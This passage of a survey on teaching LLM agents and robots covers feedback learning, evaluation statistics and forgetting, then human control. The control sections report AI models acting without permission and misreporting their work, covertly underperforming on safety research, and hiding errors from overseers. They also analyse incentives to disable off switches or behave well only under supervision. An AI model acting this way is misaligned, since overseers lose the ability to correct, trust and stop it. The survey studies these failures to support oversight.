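An LLM agent accepts much freer language than these parsers did, so a teacher can write down a procedure: "Check each invoice against the order. If the amounts differ, ask me. Otherwise, file it under the month." The system adds this text to the model's *context*, the material the model reads before producing a reply or an action. The teacher can include exceptions that may not arise during a demonstration. However, a written procedure can leave out conditions, as the rule about snow did. The study of vague requests also showed that models often start work before finding out what the person wants.

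The teacher can also record the workflow while explaining it, and have a model turn the recording into a procedure or program. Kim and colleagues did this for football tactics, but most of the steps would be similar for a recording of clicks on a screen:

1. The system adds the teacher's actions to the transcript at the moments when they happened. "Move here", for example, appears next to the position that the teacher marked.
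2. A vision-language model receives this transcript, still images from the recording, a few example programs and a list of the actions and conditions it can use.
3. The model writes a program made of actions linked by conditions, such as whether the path to the goal is clear.
4. The teacher watches the program run and also sees it as a flow diagram. The model repairs the program using the teacher's comments on either.

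The first versions were only moderately accurate. Participants rated the players' behaviour 70% correct on average, and the flow diagrams contained 77% of the steps and connections that participants thought they should. After corrections, usually one round, the diagrams improved by an average of about 17 percentage points in the paper's analysis. The behaviour's correctness rating rose by about 7 points, which could be due to chance. Seven of the 20 participants saw no improvement on either measure.

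Four of these seven had programs that got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system did not show which condition. Another participant ended a correction with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short. The model could use only the actions on its list, so nobody could teach a player to run in a curve.

How participants explained their actions seemed to affect the programs they got. Of the ten whose first program scored above 80% on at least one measure, nine had explained the purpose of their actions and seven had described more than one possible outcome. The model was worse at picking up details that participants showed but did not mention. One participant moved to the side of the field while staying close to a teammate, but mentioned only the move to the side. The resulting program allowed the player to stand anywhere on that side, even far from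 the teammate.

### Correcting an LLM in conversation

A teacher can also correct an LLM while it works, but even a short correction can be ambiguous. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user told two leading models to "be concise" after a long answer. One model shortened the answer, while the other replied that it would be concise in future and left the answer unchanged.

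This paper and Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, both published by Google DeepMind researchers in February 2026, treat learning from such feedback as a skill that a model can practise. They turn ordinary problems with known answers into lessons:

1. One model, the student, tries to solve a problem, and a program checks its answer.
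2. If the answer is wrong, a second model acts as the teacher. It can see the correct solution, or the results of tests if the problem involves writing code. It explains what went wrong without giving the answer away.
3. The student tries again. The lesson ends when the student succeeds or runs out of turns.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the student, which earns a reward only if it succeeded.

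The teacher can be a copy of the student model because its advantage comes from seeing the answer. In Klissarov and colleagues' tests, automatic checks flagged the teacher for revealing the solution in about 0.3% of cases.

Before any of this training, they tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on difficult problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning. GPT-5 generally gained more from the feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all four still failed to solve many problems after several rounds. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the same wrong answer after each of two detailed hints. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results do not show how well today's models use feedback.

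The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics lessons. It performed nearly as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a separate set of hard mathematics problems. They also tested it on other subjects, again with a teacher, and compared it with a version that had practised mathematics without one.

| Test | Before training | After practice without a teacher | After lessons with a teacher |
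|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The skill carried over to other subjects, but about two thirds of the total gain came from the language puzzles. On ten further tasks without a teacher, the model improved by an average of about 5 percentage points. Its score for navigating mazes rose from 75% to 87.5%, while its score for editing code fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

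Cook and colleagues found that lessons in mathematics helped a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, use feedback on code, and vice versa. They also gave the model problems one piece at a time, as people often explain things in conversation. Before training, it solved 92.0% of the mathematics problems when it saw each one whole, but only 62.7% when it received them in pieces. The lessons raised the second figure to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% for practice without a teacher, so most of the gap remained.

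The lessons alone did little to make the model ask questions. Cook and colleagues therefore added an earlier training stage, using conversations in which useful questions replaced some of the student's wrong answers. The model wrote these questions with access to the solution. After both stages, it was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete.

In both studies, the teacher was a model with access to the solution or test results, and a program could check the student's answer. A person who wants an email to sound friendlier has neither a known solution nor a program that can check the result. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether a model that adapts more readily to feedback might become sycophantic, for example by accepting a wrong correction, but they did not test this.

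### Where the lesson is stored

The DeepMind training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, so the improved ability to use feedback is permanent. What a teacher then tells the model in a conversation is not. Klissarov and colleagues say that turning such lessons into lasting knowledge is still an unsolved problem. An agent's developers can store a lesson in three main places:

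| Where the lesson is | How long it lasts | Can the teacher read it? | Can the teacher edit it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Until the conversation ends or the lesson drops out of the context | Yes, in the transcript | Usually by adding a correction | Start a new conversation |
| Saved text, such as a note, rule or program | Until someone changes it | Yes, if the system displays it | Yes | Delete it and check any lessons that depend on it |
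| The model's weights | Until further training changes it | No | Only indirectly, through more training | Return to an earlier copy, which also loses everything learned since |

A saved program, like the ones VAL learns, runs the same steps each time, while an LLM has to reinterpret a saved note whenever it uses it. The note is easier to write and can cover situations the teacher did not foresee, but the model may interpret it differently next time or overlook it.

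People can also read a lesson without understanding it. In Kim and colleagues' study, five of the 20 participants found the flow diagrams hard to follow as the diagrams grew more complicated. Editing a lesson can be difficult too. Arabshahi and colleagues imagine a teacher who tells LIA to keep emailing their mother but to text their brother. LIA might have to change several procedures and apply the exception when it learns new ones.

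An agent may store different parts of a lesson in different places. LIA keeps facts and procedures in a form that a program can look up, but it also trains its parser on the interpretations its user accepts. Deleting a procedure would not necessarily undo what the parser learned from the same conversation. Saved text is the most practical choice for a preference that may change, such as which relatives to text, because the teacher can find the sentence and change it. Training suits skills that are hard to put into words, such as the movements RECAP taught a robot.

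## Checking what the learner has learned

Whether a lesson is stored as text or in a network's weights, the teacher has to test the learner to find out how it will behave.

### A procedure for judging a lesson

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) defines a task by the situations the robot may start from, the instruction it receives and a test of success. A teacher can plan a check around the same three things. For the groceries, it could go as follows:

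1. *Define success before the first trial.* "Every item is in its place, nothing rests on the eggs and the doors are shut" is better than "the groceries are away".
2. *List what may vary.* This includes the products, their positions in the bag, the lighting, the cameras, the wording of the command, and interruptions such as someone closing the refrigerator.
3. *Test cases that the lesson did not include.* Choose the cases and the number of trials in advance. Change one condition at a time, so that a failure points to its cause.
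4. *Have the learner state the task back.* Ask where the flour goes, when the job is finished and what must never happen.
5. *Inspect stored knowledge where there is any.* Look for missing conditions and for false ones, such as SymSkill's belief that an object had to be in a "container".
6. *Retest old tasks after each new lesson.*

People watching the same trial can disagree about whether the robot succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, then put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Of the three researchers watching, two called this a failure and one a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that someone other than the demonstrator judge the trials, because people who have worked closely with a robot know how to set up the scene so that it succeeds.

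They also recommend a checklist of subtasks. One of their policies for serving a pancake succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it flipped the pancake every time. It usually failed to pick the pancake up afterwards, so that is the step to teach again.

### What a run of successes shows

If a robot fails with probability *q* on each trial, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect run 5% of the time is therefore

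*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 successes in 20 trials, this gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.861, or about 14%, at 95% confidence. A tester who always calculates the limit this way will set it too low in at most 5% of tests. For a long run of *n* trials with no failures, the limit is close to 3/*n*.

| Successes | Observed failure rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
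| 1 of 1 | 0% | 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 45% |
| 20 of 20 | 0% | 14% |
| 18 of 20 | 10% | 28% |
| 100 of 100 | 0% | 3% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0% | 0.3% |

*Physical AI* (2026) gives a minimum success rate of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%. A one-sided interval would put that limit at about 14%, but the paper uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

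The result in the last row comes from RL-100, whose thousand trials covered eight tasks. The 0.3% limit therefore applies to that mix of tasks, not to each task. If the trials were divided evenly, each task would have 125 trials and a limit of about 2.4%.

Comparing two learners takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, a tester needs about 356 trials of each to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. With 20 trials of each, the worse learner would come out ahead about a fifth of the time. Giving partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed, because each trial provides more information. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish by counting successes but only 18 by scoring progress.

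### Why the limit applies only to the conditions tested

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of failure stays the same. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to break these assumptions: stopping only once enough trials have succeeded, and testing while the light changes at sunset. If a simulated learner always picks the same action in the same situation, twenty runs from one starting position count as one trial. As *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out, the relevant count for claims about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects tested.

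Suppose an owner watches the robot put away twenty cartons of one brand, on one shelf, at noon. The 14% limit applies only to that brand, shelf and light. A thousand successes would lower the limit to 0.3% under the same conditions but provide no limit for glass bottles in the evening.

A change in the robot's surroundings can make a policy that worked fail. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all 8 attempts from the same starting arrangements of the shirt. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400.

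It is hard to guess which changes will matter. The simulated robots in *RoboLab* (2026) coped with shadows and 500-fold changes in brightness, but they often failed if the wrist camera was slightly out of place. They were less sensitive to the position of the external camera, but on a real robot, moving the external camera reduced the success of all three policies in *OA-WAM* (2026) by 20 to 50 percentage points. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which compared six models in simulation, changes to the camera and the robot reduced performance the most.

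Rearranging familiar objects can harm performance just as much. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), two policies did well on the layouts they had learned but failed every attempt at all five tasks tested when two objects swapped places. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), changes during the task also reduced one model's success rate from 79.0% to 58.3%.

### New lessons can damage old ones

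Training a network on a new task changes the weights it uses for old ones. The resulting loss of old skills is called catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They taught a VLA five one-armed tasks, one after another, using 500 demonstrations of each, and scored its attempts from 0 to 100 with partial credit. A copy of the model that learned only to stack bowls scored 100 on that task, and one that learned only to hang up a cup scored 97.5. The model that learned all five tasks scored 20 on the bowls and 0 on the cup at the end.

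The remedy for forgetting is experience replay, which mixes stored demonstrations of old tasks into the training for each new task. When the researchers stored 100 demonstrations in total and drew 20% of the training batches from them, the final scores were 100 and 95. Storing only ten demonstrations also prevented forgetting on average. When only 5% of the batches came from old demonstrations, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21 points. At 50%, scores on earlier tasks improved, but the model learned new tasks less well.

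Forgetting has looked milder in simulation. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), replaying 2% of the old data limited the loss to about 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with 40 to 50 for small models with no earlier training. Without replay, the VLAs also forgot most of what they had learned, though brief retraining could restore it. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) avoided most forgetting without replay by combining a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning and updates to only a small set of added weights. Forgetting returned when any one of the three was removed. Zhu, Hong and colleagues argue that simulated tests make VLAs look more resistant than they are, partly because the tasks are similar and may overlap with the models' earlier training.

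An owner can detect severe forgetting with a few trials. If a task used to work 95% of the time and its success rate hasn't changed, two or more failures in five attempts would happen only about 2% of the time. A smaller decline is easy to miss, because a robot whose success rate has fallen to 80% will still fail at most once in five attempts about 74% of the time.

### How people test a learner

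In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) had ten people teach a simulated robot to build walls out of blocks. The participants knew that a researcher was playing the robot. The researcher followed rules for what the robot could learn and say. The participants' instructions served five purposes: to introduce a concept, expand on it, evaluate the learner, correct it, or revise an earlier instruction.

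Teachers checked what the learner had learned in three ways. Some built a wall and asked, "Is this a wall?" Others asked the robot to describe what it had made, or told it to build a wall. Building a wall is the strongest test of a procedure, since a learner can guess the answer to a yes/no question and can describe a wall without being able to build one. One teacher also taught the limits of a concept by scattering the blocks of a blue wall and saying that this was not a blue wall.

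Nine of the ten people used gestures, such as circling objects with the mouse pointer, mostly when they introduced or expanded on a concept. A learner could not identify the objects from the words "these are green" alone. Teaching styles also varied. One person finished in 46 turns of conversation and another took 223.

When the robot said "I cannot do that", one teacher asked why, and the robot could only repeat itself. Ramaraj and colleagues suggest that the robot should help the teacher find the missing concept. The learner in the study was idealised and needed only one example, so the study shows how people try to teach it but not how well their lessons would work on a real robot.

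### How a teacher's picture of the learner goes wrong

People judge a robot partly by its appearance, by robots in films and by other robots they have met. In *Task Instruction*, Shah, Gluck and colleagues point out that these are poor guides because two robots that look identical may run different software.

In one imaginary example, a robot is learning to clean a window. It says "I think I've got it now", moves a sponge up and down a few times and announces that it is done, though there is still cleaning fluid on the glass. The teacher explains that it must continue until the fluid is gone. The robot replies "Got it", which is no better evidence that it has learned the task than its first claim was.

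A person who can explain a job clearly can usually do it to some extent. In a robot, an LLM may write the explanation while a separate policy moves the arm, so the explanation can be correct even if the policy learned nothing. A successful run can also mislead the teacher. A person who folds one shirt neatly can probably fold another, but a robot that replays a recorded movement may be able to fold only that shirt in that position. A single success is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

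A learner can correct a teacher's mistaken idea of what it has learned by showing its predictions. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had 87 people teach a virtual learner to sort objects into bins, some by distance and others by shape. In one version, whenever the teacher picked up an object, the learner first moved towards the bin it predicted for that object. It moved faster when it was more confident.

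Some of the learners started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. Seeing their predictions led teachers to give more examples of the shape rule, and these learners then performed better. Others could not perceive shape, so the display could not help them learn the rule, but it gave their teachers a more accurate idea of how little they knew. Every teacher taught without the display first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. When the learner always moved at the same speed, teachers tended to overestimate the learner, possibly because it seemed equally sure every time.

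The researchers then tried the idea on a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected. Only 9 of 17 participants understood the signal. The others thought the robot was watching them or nodding, and the display did not help them. A teacher therefore needs to know what a display means.

Another approach is to compare what the teacher meant to teach with what the learner picked up. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tested this with 150 people who taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle. The participants showed the robot three tokens at a time and wrote down what they were trying to teach. If someone wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens, the robot learns "small". A signal that reports only whether the robot learned something would be positive, and would encourage the teacher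 to repeat the mistake.

The group that received this simple signal taught an average of 9.5 concepts out of 13. A second group, which received a score based on an LLM's comparison of intention and result, averaged 10.5, and a third, which received neither, averaged 8.9. The difference between the first two groups was only just significant, on a one-sided test. People who received the score also reported high frustration and no better understanding of how the robot learned. The score seems to have helped them avoid bad lessons without showing what was wrong with those lessons.

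### InterPReT: laypeople who restructure the policy

Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, let teachers shape the policy in words as well as train it by demonstration. Their learner drives a car in a racing game:

1. The teacher gives instructions, such as "slow down at turns", and drives the car to demonstrate.
2. An LLM turns the instructions into a small program that specifies which features affect the steering, accelerator and brake.
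3. Training on the demonstrations sets the numbers in the program, such as how strongly the car steers towards the middle of the road.
4. The teacher reads a summary of the strategy in plain English, watches the car drive from any chosen start, and adds or removes instructions and demonstrations.

The study had 34 participants, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and half used a system that trained an ordinary neural network on demonstrations alone. Each participant decided when to stop teaching, after at least four test drives.

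On the track used for teaching, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, averaging 51.5 for InterPReT and 49.6 for the other system. The InterPReT group needed about 5,500 recorded steps of driving, compared with 9,700. Its cars were also more robust, with an average speed that was higher by 8.1 on ten new tracks, by 8.5 from awkward starting positions on the original track, and by 11.0 when the researchers added random errors to the controls. All three differences were statistically significant.

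Participants rated the two systems as equally usable. The InterPReT group had taught a more robust policy but could not tell that it was more robust. Their expectations of how their cars would do on new tracks were not significantly higher than the other group's.

Teachers learned from the summary which words the system could interpret. After one summary used "border" for a measure of how sharp a corner was, a participant told the car to go at full speed when "border<0.4", and the LLM put that condition into the program. The summary mainly describes the program's structure, not the numbers set during training, so the teacher still has to watch the car drive. The LLM also rewrites the whole program after each new instruction, which could change behaviour that was already right.

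InterPReT cannot do better than its demonstrations. If a teacher says "go fast" while driving slowly, it treats that speed as fast. InterPReT also received exact measurements of the car and track instead of camera images. Most people already know how to describe good driving. The results exclude one participant whose car did worse than a car that only steered left.

InterPReT's teachers can also remove a single early mistake, which VAL's undo button did not allow. Zhou and MacLellan concluded that teachers need several ways to correct a lesson, especially if the system asks for fewer confirmations. For example, teachers could reword an instruction, delete a step or drag it to another part of the task.

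Teachers can improve as well. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) found that beginners left some situations undemonstrated and gave ambiguous examples even in simple tasks. Feedback designed to improve their teaching made it about 169 to 180% more efficient. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), Zhu, Sun and Howard trained beginners to give better demonstrations of simple movements. Their teaching improved by an average of 79%, measured by how accurately the robot learned the skill, and by 64% on skills the training had not covered.

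## Keeping taught behaviour under human control

A teacher can test a robot in only a limited number of situations, so somebody still has to supervise it once it is at work. Teaching makes supervision easier in some ways. An owner who taught the robot in words can often read back the goal it stored, and the robot can ask for confirmation before it acts, as STARS did. An owner who has stopped the robot's arm many times during lessons also knows how to stop it when something goes wrong later.

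Confirmation helps only if the learner waits for it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after internal tests in which the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI also wanted the model to give up less easily on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

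### Mistakes the teacher cannot see

Teachers correct only what they notice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained on people's comparisons of video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. People approved of these clips, and training reinforced the behaviour. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

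*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of failure mathematically. In its model, the learner sees the whole situation, while the person judging it sees only part and guesses the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the learner to make its behaviour look as good as possible to that person. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the person sees. If the log doesn't mention a program, the person can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

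The same thing could happen in a kitchen. Suppose a robot breaks a jar. To the owner, leaving the pieces in view has a value of −5, and hiding them behind the cereal has a value of −6, because somebody may cut a hand on them. An owner who sees neither jar nor pieces thinks there is a probability *h* that the robot has hidden a broken jar. Otherwise the jar must still be in the bag, which has a value of 0, so the owner values the scene at −6*h* on average. If *h* is 20%, that is −1.2, which is better than −5, so the owner's judgements teach the robot to hide the pieces. They would teach it to leave the pieces in view only if *h* were above about 83%.

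Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when the learner makes people overestimate its work by more than the best policy would, and gets better judgements as a result. The learner need not intend to deceive. In *overjustification*, the learner does worse work to stop people from underestimating it. For example, a robot whose owner suspects it of skipping items might hold every tin up to the camera and take twice as long. Lang and colleagues proved that if feedback favours another policy over the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person giving feedback.

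One remedy is to make the training program allow for what the person cannot see. In four small tests with a simulated person, this produced the best policy three times and ordinary training never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the remaining test, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the program cannot learn from any number of judgements which behaviour the person prefers. This method also requires knowing what the person believes, which varies from one person to the next. As alternatives, Lang and colleagues mention combining easily collected judgements with a few based on a full inspection, and letting people question the learner about what they cannot see.

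Inspections work best if the learner cannot predict them. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small simulated world with a forbidden shortcut. The learner loses 30 points for taking it if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, and it can always see whether the supervisor is there. The highest-scoring policy therefore takes the long way round only under supervision. They suggest random inspections, which would always give the learner a reason to behave as if it were being watched.

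A learner can also perform below its ability without anyone noticing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. In the main result, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when they presented matching tasks as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem. Staff noticed it when their projects stalled, and one project that had been stuck for days moved quickly once they switched to another model.

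The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI found no evidence that it was strategic. With an open refusal, the researchers would at least have known what was missing. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, one automatic grader used in training sometimes rated covert underperformance above both an open refusal and complete work. OpenAI could not establish whether this caused the behaviour.

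### What a learner learns from an interruption

A teacher who notices a mistake and stops the robot in time can still teach it something unintended. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, ignoring walking time, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner only wanted to keep it dry. If it could disable its off switch, it would have an incentive to do that too.

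Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy rather than an event in its surroundings. When somebody presses the button, an *interruption policy* temporarily chooses the robot's actions, for example by stopping all movement or backing away from an edge. Whether an interruption affects what the robot learns depends on the learning rule.

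Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in a single term. Both keep a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and after each step they move that score towards a target:

Q-learning: *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the highest score of any action *a*′ available in *s*′, so the target stays the same if somebody forces the robot to do something else. In Sarsa, *a*′ is the action the robot carries out next, even if somebody forced it. Sarsa therefore gives lower scores to situations where people often interrupt the robot, and the robot learns to avoid them.

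In Orseau and Armstrong's worked example, γ is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as the one before it. An uninterrupted job that earns 0.9 points per step is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, or 1.8 in total. A job that earns 1 point per step is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if it is interrupted at least half the time. Q-learning still learns to choose the second job, while Sarsa learns to choose the first.

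Sarsa needs only a small repair, which is to calculate the target after an interruption using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs for both rules assume a finite world in which the robot can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action. Interruptions must also sometimes fail to take effect, at least early on, or the robot would never find out what happens when it carries on. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, as COACH does, can all be repaired as easily. A later analysis, summarised in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), found a similar division between agents that ignored changes somebody made to their actions and agents that adapted their behaviour to avoid the changes that reduced their reward.

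How designers build the interruption also matters. In another of Leike and colleagues' simulated worlds, the robot has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. Half the time, an interruption holds it there until the attempt ends after 100 steps, and the robot loses a point at every step. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The detour lowers the score by a few points and an interruption lowers it by well over 100, so the highest-scoring policy presses the button. Q-learning doesn't prevent this, because the interruption holds the robot in place instead of overriding its action, so the robot learns about the interruption as part of its world.

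Safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward function is already correct, so an interruption contains no information about the task. In interactive task learning, interruptions usually do contain such information. An owner who grabs the robot's arm above the eggs wants it to learn from the interruption, as it would with EIL.

A learner that only tries to avoid interventions may avoid the task too. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give the example of a simulated lander with an emergency stop that cuts in when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that learns only to avoid interventions, kept the lander away from the ground altogether. Avoiding interventions leads to the right policy if the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, but if the supervisor objects only to one bad action in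 one situation, many useless policies avoid interventions equally well.

The paper's own method, RIFT, starts with a policy that contains some knowledge of the task, such as one cloned from demonstrations. The learner loses a point for each intervention and is also penalised for departing from the original policy, which encourages it to keep behaviour the supervisor did not object to. With RIFT, the lander learned to land. The method helped most when interventions were rare or not very informative, but it relies on the original policy being partly right.

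A household robot would need to distinguish between kinds of interruption. If the owner stops it because the phone rings, it should learn nothing from the pause.

### When a robot should leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

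Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows a good action and stops a bad one, but makes the wrong choice with probability *p*. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × *p* = 0.6 − *p*

Waiting is better than acting as long as *p* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.95 − *p*, so waiting is better only if *p* is below 0.05.

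| Robot's confidence in the action | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1% |

In this example, a robot that favours the action should wait whenever the human is less likely to be wrong about it than the robot is. If the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the robot has any doubt. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, with the human's decision as the information.

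Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a noisily rational human, and a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The product σ² · E[π′] is the benefit of the human's knowledge, which matters more when the robot is uncertain. The product |μ| · P(C) is the robot's expected loss if the switch were triggered at random. Waiting is not always right in this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

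A robot that keeps learning becomes more certain, so it has less reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) draws attention to the same case, a robot that is too sure of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. A robot that is 99% confident needs less supervision only if it is right about 99% of the time. The robot that mistook its teacher's habit for concern about the laptop was 97% confident. With payoffs like those in the table, it would wait only for a teacher who errs less than 3% of the time.

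The robot's confidence has to match how often it is right, so designers cannot solve this by making it doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence supports is less useful, and that the loss increases with the number of actions it can choose from.

They also acknowledge that the model covers only a single decision, and that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If there were another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to people who cannot rank the options, perhaps because they want several things at once. An owner who can't decide whether a faster robot is worth the extra noise gives the robot little information by leaving the switch alone.

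A single error rate can also hide the problem of the robot hand. People might misjudge 2% of all clips but nearly every clip in which the hand blocks the view. A robot that relied on the 2% average would trust their approval too much in the clips where it was least reliable.

Many current robots, including VLAs trained only to predict movements, do not make this calculation, which is a good reason to put the off switch out of the learner's reach as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms that work outside an AI agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. People should be able to slow, pause or redirect the agent as well as shut it down. Whoever controls the agent's surroundings is also responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. The best way to stop a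 robot arm depends on what it is doing, since an arm that goes limp over the stove could drop a pan of hot oil.

### Bad teachers, tired supervisors and robots that teach themselves

Off switches and corrections depend on the judgement and intentions of the person using them. Laird and colleagues asked how anyone could be confident that a learner would stay safe when its main advantage is learning things its makers never anticipated. As a warning, they cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users got it to post offensive messages. They expected people to try to teach other learners tasks that are offensive, malicious or dangerous. They distinguished this from cyberattacks, which threaten any connected machine. A visitor who teaches a robot to unlock the back door at midnight does not have to break into its software, because the robot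 is learning as its designers intended.

Restricting who can teach the robot would help keep its behaviour under human control. Orseau and Armstrong say that people should be able to interrupt a robot only in the ways its designers specify, and mention a digitally signed message as one possible signal. In a home, it may make sense to let anybody stop the arm but let only the owners teach it, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm.

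This does not help if the bad teacher is an owner, so a robot also needs limits that lessons cannot change. The operator's penalties in *CATWAY*, which make a robot refuse an instruction that is probably unsafe, could be one such limit. A harmful rule is also easier to find in saved text than in a network's weights. But a dangerous task can consist of steps that each look harmless, such as moving a bottle of cleaning fluid to the shelf where the family keeps its drinks.

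Well-meaning supervisors get tired, particularly with methods such as HG-DAgger that need constant attention. The off-switch model shows one possible consequence. Suppose a robot is 80% sure of its actions, and its supervisor's error rate rises from 5% in the morning to 25% in the evening. The value of waiting for approval falls from 0.75 to 0.55, which is below the 0.6 for acting alone. A robot that tracked the error rate would therefore stop waiting for approval in the evening, when its supervisor was least alert.

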